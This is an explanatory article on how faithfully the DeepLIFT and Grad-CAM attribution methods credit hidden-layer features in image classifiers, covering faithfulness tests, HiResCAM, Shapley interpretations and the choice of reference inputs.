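# How faithfully DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM attribute predictions to the features inside deep networks

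## Hidden-layer features, attribution and faithfulness

DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM are attribution methods, which score how much each part of a trained neural network's input, or of a hidden layer, contributed to one of the network's predictions. Most people see these scores as a heatmap over a photograph or a medical scan. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced its method to show which regions of an image matter for a given class, in a wide range of image networks and without retraining them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT to break a prediction down into contributions from every input feature, including features that a plain gradient misses.

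In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. They argue that every method for doing this relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They also separate attribution from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. The calculation behind a heatmap rarely justifies a causal interpretation, even though the image may suggest one.

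### From pixels to logits

An image classifier turns pixel values into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, but attribution methods usually explain the logit.

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at each position it multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds the products. The sum then typically passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is an activation, the number a hidden unit outputs for a given input. One filter's activations over all positions form a grid called a feature map or channel. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature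 maps from the layer before. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in late layers to object parts.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. A feature map is the slice at one channel, and a feature vector is the column at one position, containing the activations of all channels there. In VGG16, an older classifier that researchers still use heavily, the last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 × 14 positions. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, report that this layer has 512 channels, compared with 2,048 in the last block of ResNet50, another standard network. The VGG16 layer therefore has 196 feature vectors of 512 numbers each, or about 100,000 activations in all.

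The part of the network that turns this cube into a logit is called the head. VGG16's head uses fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. Many other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and then take a weighted sum of the means for each class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) built Class Activation Mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, on this design. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference. Weighting the feature vector at each position first gives each position a score for the class, and the average of these scores is the same logit, apart from any constant term. The scores therefore show exactly how much each position contributed at the last layer. Fully connected heads with ReLUs allow no such simple breakdown.

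### The gradient, and gradient × activation

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly and the rest of the layer stays fixed. It measures sensitivity rather than contribution. One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, bring out the difference with a model of two investments. The capital after ten years is

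C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second. But if the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, multiplying each amount by its gradient gives 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both rankings are correct. The investor can use the gradients to decide where to put the next dollar and the products to see how much each investment contributed.

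If x₁ and x₂ are two activations in a hidden layer and the formula is the head, the product is gradient × activation, which is each activation multiplied by the derivative of the logit with respect to it. At the input layer, this is usually called gradient × input. An activation of zero gets no credit, however steep the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this amounts to measuring from an implicit reference of zero, whether or not zero is a sensible way to represent the feature's absence.

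In the investment model, the two products add up to the whole output. Deep networks, however, are nonlinear, so the gradient at one point can misrepresent how much an activation contributed between zero and its actual value. DeepLIFT is designed to address this problem with rules that use differences from a chosen reference. Grad-CAM stays closer to gradient × activation but averages the gradient over each feature map before multiplying.

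### Cutting the network at a hidden layer

Attribution methods score the inputs of a function, and nothing forces that function to begin at the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, use this to apply any method at any depth. They write the network as two functions, one after the other:

f = f_explain ∘ f_pre

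f_pre covers everything up to and including the chosen layer, and f_explain is the head. To explain a prediction at that layer, one runs the image through f_pre and applies the attribution method to f_explain alone, treating the activations from f_pre as the input. The map is as coarse as the layer, so one usually enlarges it to the size of the image.

Shrikumar and colleagues define DeepLIFT's contributions for any set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute the output. This set can be a hidden layer or the input pixels, but a hidden layer qualifies only if all the information used to compute the output passes through it. In a ResNet, shortcut connections can carry information around the chosen layer, and the scores at that layer then account for only part of the logit.

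*Layer Attribution*, in the documentation for the open-source PyTorch library Captum, describes versions of gradient × activation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT that let users choose a layer by passing it as an argument. DeepLIFT and gradient × activation return one score per activation, or about 100,000 scores at VGG16's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM sums over the channels and returns one score per position, or 196 scores at the same layer.

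In ordinary use, the two methods also attribute predictions to opposite ends of the network. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, so f_pre contains all the convolutional layers. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail, which the fully connected layers lose. DeepLIFT usually attributes to the pixels, so f_pre does nothing and f_explain is the entire network. In VGG16, this means Grad-CAM explains only the last three of the sixteen layers of weights, while DeepLIFT explains all of them.

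A figure that sets a smooth Grad-CAM map beside a speckled DeepLIFT map compares attributions at different layers. The Grad-CAM map shows which positions in the last feature maps mattered to the head, while the DeepLIFT map shows which pixels mattered to the whole network. Rao and colleagues call the Grad-CAM task significantly easier, and they found that the gap between some methods almost disappeared when they ran them at the same layer. They tested gradient × input, a close relative of DeepLIFT, but not DeepLIFT itself.

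A map computed at a hidden layer does not account for f_pre. VGG16 normally takes images 224 pixels wide, so each cell of an enlarged 14 × 14 map covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, but the feature vector at that cell draws on a much wider patch of the image. A bright cell means that the head gave weight to the feature vector there, which does not necessarily mean that the pixels directly underneath produced it.

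### What "faithful" can mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more concretely for heatmaps, which should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

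Neither definition can be tested directly, because nobody has access to a network's true reasoning to compare with the map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which deals with text, explains that researchers therefore use proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. For image attribution, most proxies address one of four questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

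The most basic test of an attribution map is whether it depends on the learned weights at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compute the map again. In a companion test, they train the network on shuffled labels. If the map barely changes, it carries no information about what the model learned, so it cannot help anyone debug the model. They also show that an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Passing these tests does not establish that a map is faithful, because it can change completely with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

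An attribution map should also give no credit to evidence the model cannot use. Testing this requires a model for which the correct attribution is at least partly known in advance. Rao and colleagues build one by arranging four photographs in a grid and giving each its own classification head, with no connections from the other three. If the map for one head highlights a disconnected photograph, the map is wrong, because that photograph cannot have affected the head's output. The test detects only this kind of error, so a map that highlights the wrong pixels within the connected photograph can still pass.

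The most common tests check whether the highlighted evidence controls the output. The experimenter removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, or restores them in that order to a blank image, and tracks the model's score. Zhang and McMillan call success on these tests output faithfulness. The problem is that a grey patch put in place of removed pixels is still an input, and its shape and location can affect the network's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that results also depend on how many pixels the experimenter removes at a time and on whether they track confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

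*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammography classifiers, tests the heatmaps separately from the classifier's reliance on the lesion. It replaces between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, and measures how much further the score falls when the most salient pixels are replaced first than when the least salient are. Weight randomisation is a separate control. Another test, which involves no heatmap, fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue to see whether the classifier relies on it. Without this test, a map that ignores the lesion is hard to judge, because the map may be wrong or the classifier may never have used the lesion.

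Showing that highlighted pixels control the output does not show which hidden features they act through. Zhang and McMillan observe that a partly blanked image can regain its original label through hidden features that were irrelevant to the original prediction. They reserve the term internal faithfulness for evidence that acts through the features that produced that prediction. This is the most relevant kind of faithfulness for anyone who wants to know about hidden features, but removing pixels cannot establish it. Testing for it requires intervening inside the network. They switch off the channels that supported the original prediction and check whether the highlighted pixels can still restore the label. If they can, the pixels control the output through other channels.

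### Plausibility is a separate matter

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it must be kept separate from faithfulness. They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. They also reject better human performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answer.

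The same objection applies to the popular practice of scoring image heatmaps by their overlap with a region that an expert has outlined. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) illustrates this with a brain tumour dataset in which earlier work had predicted the tumour type from non-tumour information. If a classifier uses those cues, a faithful map will highlight areas outside the tumour and score worse than an unfaithful map that always marks the tumour.

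An implausible map can be useful because it may reveal that a network relies on the wrong features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on image-search pictures in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, a poor basis for telling the two professions apart. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is consistent with the map, but balancing such a lopsided training set would probably have helped whatever the map had shown.

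Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input.

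## How Grad-CAM assigns relevance to feature maps

Grad-CAM gives each channel of the chosen layer one coefficient for the class in question, then sums the feature maps weighted by these coefficients. How well the method works depends mostly on whether one coefficient per channel is enough. It is enough in a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, but in VGG16 and other networks whose heads weight positions differently, the map can highlight places that had no effect on the logit.

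### The algorithm, and what each step discards

Write A_k(p) for the activation of channel k at position p, y for the logit of the class, and Z for the number of positions in the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues run the image through the network and then run one backward pass from y to the chosen layer, which yields a derivative for every activation. They average the derivatives over all positions of each channel:

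α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_p ∂y/∂A_k(p)

They then multiply each feature map by its coefficient, add the results across channels, and set negative totals to zero:

L(p) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(p) )

Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, then enlarges this grid of scores to the size of the image. Most software also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Starting from the logit leaves out the competition between classes. An activation that raises the logits for "tiger cat" and "boxer" by the same amount does nothing to separate the two, yet it counts fully in both maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, works out what happens if one starts from the class probability instead. Before the ReLU, the map for class c becomes

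p_c · Σ_{j≠c} p_j · (L_c − L_j)

where p_j is the probability of class j and L_j is the ordinary logit map for that class, also without the ReLU. Whatever the class shares with its likely rivals cancels out. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, and the probability map did not. That does not make the logit map wrong, since the dog may have raised the logit for "tiger cat" while raising the one for "boxer" even more. The probability also has a weakness of its own. For one picture to which a ResNet-18 assigned the label "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the gradients all but vanished and the map missed the animal.

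Averaging the derivatives over positions loses information about where in the image a channel mattered. A channel that supports the class in one place and opposes it in another gets a single coefficient somewhere in between. Summing over channels then loses information about which features were responsible, so two channels with large, opposite effects at the same position can cancel out and leave that position blank in the heatmap.

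The ReLU removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justify it partly by a localisation test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They draw a box around the largest highlighted region and compare it with the labelled object. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. But a map can locate objects well without being faithful to the network. In the same experiments, replacing every derivative with its absolute value lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, even though this erases the difference between evidence for and against the class.

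In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) calls the ReLU a visualisation heuristic and notes that Grad-CAM lacks completeness, meaning that its scores need not add up to the change in the output. Cai likewise treats the map before the ReLU as the real explanation. To recover the negative values that the ReLU discards, Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients, which highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

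Rescaling a map discards the magnitude of its scores, so a map whose largest score is tiny looks as bright as one whose largest score accounts for most of the logit.

### Why the map is exact for a linear head

Suppose that the chosen layer feeds directly into global average pooling, and that a linear layer with one weight w_k per channel and a bias b follows. The logit is then

y = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_p A_k(p)

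Raising any activation in channel k by one unit raises the logit by w_k/Z, wherever in the image that activation sits. All the derivatives in a channel are therefore equal, and averaging them loses nothing: α_k = w_k/Z. Before the ReLU, the score at position p is

L(p) = (1/Z) · Σ_k w_k · A_k(p)

These scores sum to y − b over all positions, so each score is exactly what its position contributed. After rescaling for display, the scores are only proportional to the contributions. Class Activation Mapping produces the same map up to a constant factor, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a generalisation of that method.

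The proof covers ResNets and other common networks, but only when Grad-CAM is applied to the layer that feeds the pooling. Cai notes that this is usually not the last convolution, because a normalisation step and a ReLU come between the convolution and the pooling. The ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative, so the derivatives at the convolution's raw output are no longer the same at every position. Someone who passes the wrong layer name to a software library can lose the guarantee without noticing.

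### When the head weights positions differently

A fully connected head has a separate weight for every channel at every position. For example, a layer might have one channel and two positions, left and right, with an activation of 2 at each. If the head gives the left activation a weight of 1 and the right a weight of 0, the logit is 2 and the derivatives are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average derivative, 0.5, giving a map of (1, 1). This assigns half the relevance to the right position, which the head does not use. Gradient × activation correctly gives (2, 0).

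Changing the numbers produces other errors:

| Activations (left, right) | Derivatives | Gradient × activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

With activations of 0 and 4, the layer contributes nothing to the logit, yet Grad-CAM gives all of its credit to the position with activation 4, which the logit doesn't use. Rescaling then shows that position at full strength. With derivatives of 1 and −1, the left position supports the class and the right one opposes it equally, but Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to zero, so the map is blank.

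The same kind of error occurs with trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found it with a VGG16 variant whose head had no access to the lower part of the image.

Fanale describes the Grad-CAM map without its ReLU as a first-order Taylor expansion of the logit. This is accurate only when the derivatives within each channel are equal, because a first-order expansion multiplies each activation by its own derivative.

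Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, put a general bound on the error. They arrange the derivatives in a matrix G, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every entry with the mean of its column, giving a second matrix, Ḡ. If the activations change by a small amount ΔA, the class score changes by roughly the sum of the products of G and ΔA. Predicting that change from Grad-CAM's coefficients instead produces an error of at most

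‖G − Ḡ‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first factor is zero only if the gradient is the same at every position of each channel, as in the linear case above.

Their measurements suggest that real gradients are far from this. The best single spatial pattern, shared by all channels and scaled separately for each, accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of squared derivatives. Grad-CAM also imposes a single shared pattern, but a flat one, which cannot account for more than the best pattern does. Averaging therefore discarded at least 65% of the sum in those gradients.

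### HiResCAM

The obvious repair is to leave out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own derivative and only then add up the channels:

H(p) = Σ_k (∂y/∂A_k(p)) · A_k(p)

This is gradient × activation with the channels summed at each position.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, applied at the last convolutional layer, is faithful for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer. In such a network the logit is a bias plus a weighted sum of the activations, so the derivative of the logit with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. HiResCAM's value at position p, H(p), is therefore the part of the sum that comes from that position. Grad-CAM first averages the weights within each channel, so its map no longer matches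 the network's calculation. When global average pooling comes before the linear layer, the weights within a channel are already equal and the two methods give the same map. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples of this architecture.

Draelos and Carin state that the proof does not extend to heads with several fully connected layers, or to earlier layers of any network. This excludes the standard VGG16, where HiResCAM avoids the error that comes from averaging but still treats a nonlinear head as linear.

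Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same maps on standard ResNets and DenseNets, so Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They trained these on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects in 20 classes, and measured the distance between each method's map and the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because, for these networks, its map is by definition the record of the locations used. Grad-CAM's map differed from that record in every class, with average distances from 0.63 to 3.03, although these are hard to interpret without a scale.

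They also had crowd workers compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, which gave 3,750 answers. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% chose HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects, at 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% for the ResNet variant. Grad-CAM's maps were more convincing even though they were less accurate. In two chest CT examples, however, Grad-CAM's wider highlights made the network look worse than it was. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

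Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues more recently compared both methods on VOC photographs and brain MRI scans, using EfficientNets, a family of compact image classifiers. They apply both methods at the last convolution, where the two maps can differ. "Lift" in the table is the share of the map's total that falls inside the target, divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1.

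| Measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, median lift | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Brain MRI, peak inside the tumour | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| VOC, median lift | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| VOC, peak inside the object's box | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| VOC, overlap with the box | 37.8% | 34.8% |

HiResCAM concentrates more of its map on the target, and Grad-CAM's broader maps fill more of a large box, but these differences don't establish which map is more faithful. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method keeps only the strongest few spatial patterns in the gradient, yet it reached a lift of 2.19 on the MRI scans, higher than HiResCAM reached at the same layer with the full gradient. If discarding part of the gradient improves the score, the score measures concentration on the target rather than how accurately the map reflects the head.

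### Why earlier layers give worse maps

The last layer's grid is coarse, so Grad-CAM can miss small or thin targets. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed thin bicycles and suggested that the 14 × 14 resolution was the reason. The problem is worse on the MRI scans, where the last grid is only 8 × 8. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of one cell, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of cases, compared with 5.7% for HiResCAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells for the peak to land inside it reliably.

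Grad-CAM produces worse maps at earlier layers, even though those layers have finer grids. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it at successive layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and a 200-layer ResNet, and found that the highlights drifted away from the object at layers closer to the input. In the ResNet, maps from neighbouring layers were similar, but they changed more wherever the network reduced its resolution. The researchers attribute the decline to early units responding to small patches and local features that matter mainly to the next few layers.

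Averaging gradients over positions adds to the problem. An early channel might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur, on the cat, the sofa and the curtain. Later layers combine those edges with their surroundings, so an edge can support "cat" in one place and count against it in another. A single coefficient for the channel cannot represent both effects, so the channel's contribution to the map mostly shows where the edges are.

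An experiment by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues supports this explanation, although it uses SVD-Grad-CAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM that cleans up each channel's gradient before averaging it to one number. On the MRI scans, adding a map from an earlier 30 × 30 layer to the last layer's map lowered the share of peaks inside the tumour from 20.5% to 18.7%. Combining the same two layers with weights that varied by position raised the share from 25.8% to 43.3%. The earlier layer therefore held useful information about location that one coefficient per channel could not extract.

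### Grad-CAM coefficients as Shapley values

Cai grounds these methods in game theory. The Shapley value divides the result of a joint effort among the players by giving each player the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. In Cai's version, the players are the positions of the hidden layer, and the result is the class score. A position's whole feature vector is included when the position is present and set to zero when it is absent.

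Calculating this exactly would require running the head on every subset of positions, which is hopeless for a grid of 196. Cai therefore replaces the head with its first-order Taylor approximation at the actual activations. Under that approximation, position p always adds the same amount, whichever positions joined before it:

Σ_k (∂y/∂A_k(p)) · A_k(p)

The average over all orders is this same amount, which is the HiResCAM score. Grad-CAM replaces the derivatives in each channel with their mean, so it generally loses the Shapley property. Cai defends this averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy or close to zero, while activations preserve the image's layout more reliably. At the layer before global average pooling, both methods produce the Shapley values.

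The theorem is correct, but it proves less than its name suggests. Shapley values are valuable because they divide up the effects of players that interact, and a linear approximation has no interactions. Any additive game would give the same answer. It is harder to establish whether the approximation still holds when whole feature vectors drop to zero, which is a large change. The earlier proofs showed that it holds exactly for a linear head, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this for a head like VGG16's.

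Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, partly addresses this by adding the second-order term of the expansion, which requires one more backward pass. It then averages the corrected coefficients over positions, as Grad-CAM does. Cai tested it on 12 networks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a composite score out of 100 that is higher for maps that are compact, stable and sufficient to preserve the network's confidence. The gains were very small. At the layer before pooling, ResNet-50 scored 78.77 with ShapleyCAM and 78.64 with Grad-CAM, and VGG16 scored 78.25 and 78.14. There was little to correct for ResNet-50 because its head is linear at that layer, so the logit has no second-order term and the whole correction comes from a log-probability that Cai adds to the logit.

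*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's averaged gradient with each channel's Shapley value, which it approximates using DeepLIFT. Because the players in this Shapley calculation are whole channels, each channel still gets a single coefficient that applies at every position.

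## How DeepLIFT assigns relevance to hidden units

Grad-CAM and gradient × activation depend on the slope of the logit at a single point. DeepLIFT instead runs the network on the actual image and on a reference, then divides the difference between the two logits among the units. It can therefore credit units that a gradient misses, and the credits add up to the whole difference. But there are many ways to divide the same total, and DeepLIFT's division depends on the reference, the rule for each nonlinearity, and details of the network's construction that don't affect its output.

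### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

The user picks a reference input, such as a black image, and runs it through the network. Every unit then has two activations, x on the actual image and x⁰ on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues write Δx for the difference x − x⁰, and Δt for the same difference in the output t. Each unit xᵢ in a layer receives a contribution C(xᵢ), and the contributions must satisfy summation-to-delta:

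Σᵢ C(xᵢ) = Δt

A unit's multiplier is its contribution divided by its difference, m = C/Δx. It resembles a derivative, but covers the whole step from the reference to the actual value. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If x feeds several units yⱼ, which in turn feed t, then

m(x→t) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

A single backward pass from the logit therefore gives the multipliers for every layer, once each operation has a rule of its own.

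Convolutions and fully connected layers follow the Linear rule. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ.

A nonlinearity such as a ReLU has only one input, which must receive all of Δy. The Rescale rule therefore sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx, which is the slope of the line between the reference point and the actual point on a graph of the nonlinearity. When Δx is close to zero, the rule uses the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

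### Where the gradient is zero

Consider a small network with two inputs:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b))

The output rises from 0 to 1 as a + b rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At a = b = 1, a small change in either input has no effect, so the gradient and gradient × input are both zero. Removing one input at a time also leaves the output unchanged, because the other input is enough to keep it at 1.

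With a reference of a = b = 0, the two runs give these values:

| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − (a + b) | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from h to y is −1. The Rescale rule gives a multiplier of −1/−2 = 0.5 from z to h, and the Linear rule gives −1 from a to z. The product of all three is 0.5, and since Δa = 1, a contributes 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for b, and the two contributions add up to the change of 1 in y.

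Gradients also jump at thresholds. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input assigns zero to x when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, it assigns slightly more than 10 to x and about −10 to the bias. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule assigns the unit's output to x, and this value rises from zero without a jump.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which avoids saturation and threshold problems by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. Yet when Shrikumar and colleagues compared it with gradient × input on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the two methods performed about equally well. They concluded that saturation and threshold effects were probably uncommon on MNIST.

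### Inputs that cancel each other

The Rescale rule has a blind spot of its own. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as

min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q)

With p = 3, q = 1 and a reference of zero, p receives 3 through the direct connection and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. q receives all the credit, 1. If p were the smaller number, it would receive all the credit instead. Gradients and Integrated Gradients divide the credit the same way, although the output depends on both numbers being large enough.

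The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative terms that reach a nonlinearity, here +3 from p and −1 from q. It measures the effect of each term with and without the other and averages the two. The +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 on its own and by 2 when the −1 is present, an average of 2.5. The −1 has no effect on its own and lowers the output by 1 when the +3 is present, an average of −0.5. This leaves p with 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and q with 0.5. The averages are Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive terms and the negative terms.

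RevealCancel can also assign credit to noise. If small positive and negative inputs cancel and a unit never fires, the Rescale rule may give them no credit, while RevealCancel assigns opposite contributions to the two groups. In a test on simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected one. Captum implements only Rescale, so its scores have the problem with min(p, q).

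### Stopping at a hidden layer

To score a hidden layer, one starts with a multiplier of 1 at the logit, works back through the head, and stops at that layer. The contribution of channel k at position p is then

C_k(p) = m_k(p) · (A_k(p) − A⁰_k(p))

where A⁰_k(p) is the activation on the reference. The rest of the backward pass is unnecessary, since the multipliers depend on the layers after this one and the activations they produce.

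The pass should start at the logit, since probabilities close to 1 cause problems for both DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, applied to x₁ + x₂. With a reference of zero, inputs of 50 and 0 receive contributions of 0.5 and 0. If both inputs are 100, each receives only 0.25, even though x₁ has doubled. For a softmax over several classes, they suggest subtracting each unit's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, which removes the evidence that the classes share.

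The contributions can then be added in two directions. Adding over channels gives a score per position, which makes a heatmap. Adding over positions gives a score per channel, which shows how much of the change went through each feature. Here is an invented layer with two channels and two positions:

| | Left | Right | Channel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
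| Position score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two largest contributions cancel on the left and leave the heatmap blank there, as can also happen with Grad-CAM. The channel scores don't show that each channel both raised and lowered the logit. The full set of contributions is therefore worth keeping, even if only the heatmap goes into a figure. LIFT-CAM, the method in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, uses these channel scores as approximate Shapley values.

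*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) notes that DeepLIFT's scores add up to the same total at every layer, and that this total equals the change in the output, provided that no shortcut carries information around the layer. Captum can return the difference between the total and the actual change. This helps catch programming errors, but a small difference is poor evidence that the credit went to the right units. For min(3, 1), Rescale gives (0, 1) and RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5), and both pass the check because their scores add up to 1. A rule that gave all the credit to one randomly chosen unit would also pass.

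### Choosing the reference

Two obvious references for a hidden layer are its activations on a reference image and zeros. These can differ even when the reference image is all zeros, because biases can keep units active. Captum takes a reference at the network's input, zeros by default, and runs it forward to the chosen layer. To use zeros at the layer itself, a user has to split the network there and treat the layers after it as the whole model.

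The choice can reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose the head computes y = 2·A₁ − A₂:

| Unit | On the image | On the reference image | Contribution against the reference image | Contribution against zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unit A₁ supplies the entire logit of 6, but it is equally active on the reference image, so it explains none of the difference between the two logits. Unit A₂ is inactive on the image but gets credit against the reference image, where it is active and lowers the logit. An all-zero reference is suitable for finding where the logit came from, but no image may ever produce that state, and the head's output there may mean little. A reference image always gives the head a realistic state, but the scores then describe only the differences between the two images.

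Choosing the reference input is another problem. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. They used zeros for MNIST, where the background is black. For DNA they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores from several references made by shuffling the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has no visible signal and gives a network output near zero. They warn that a doctored photograph could also produce a low output but add artefacts. A pixel that matches the reference gets a contribution of zero, so with a black reference DeepLIFT cannot highlight the black parts of an object.

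*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference as DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinearities. It also covers DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over several references. These averaged scores add up to the output minus the average output on those references.

In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They applied their own extension of DeepLIFT to VMamba, a recent image classifier, and calculated the rank correlation between each relevance map and the one for a reference of uniform mean colour. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

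| Reference | Mean change in logit | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Strong blur | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

Black and mean-colour references gave almost the same total relevance but nearly unrelated maps. The two references are easy to confuse because many classifiers subtract the mean colour from every image before processing it, so a reference of zeros represents mean colour rather than black.

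### When DeepLIFT equals gradient × input

Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. At each nonlinearity f with input z, the derivative gives way to

(f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

and at the end one multiplies by x − x⁰ instead of x.

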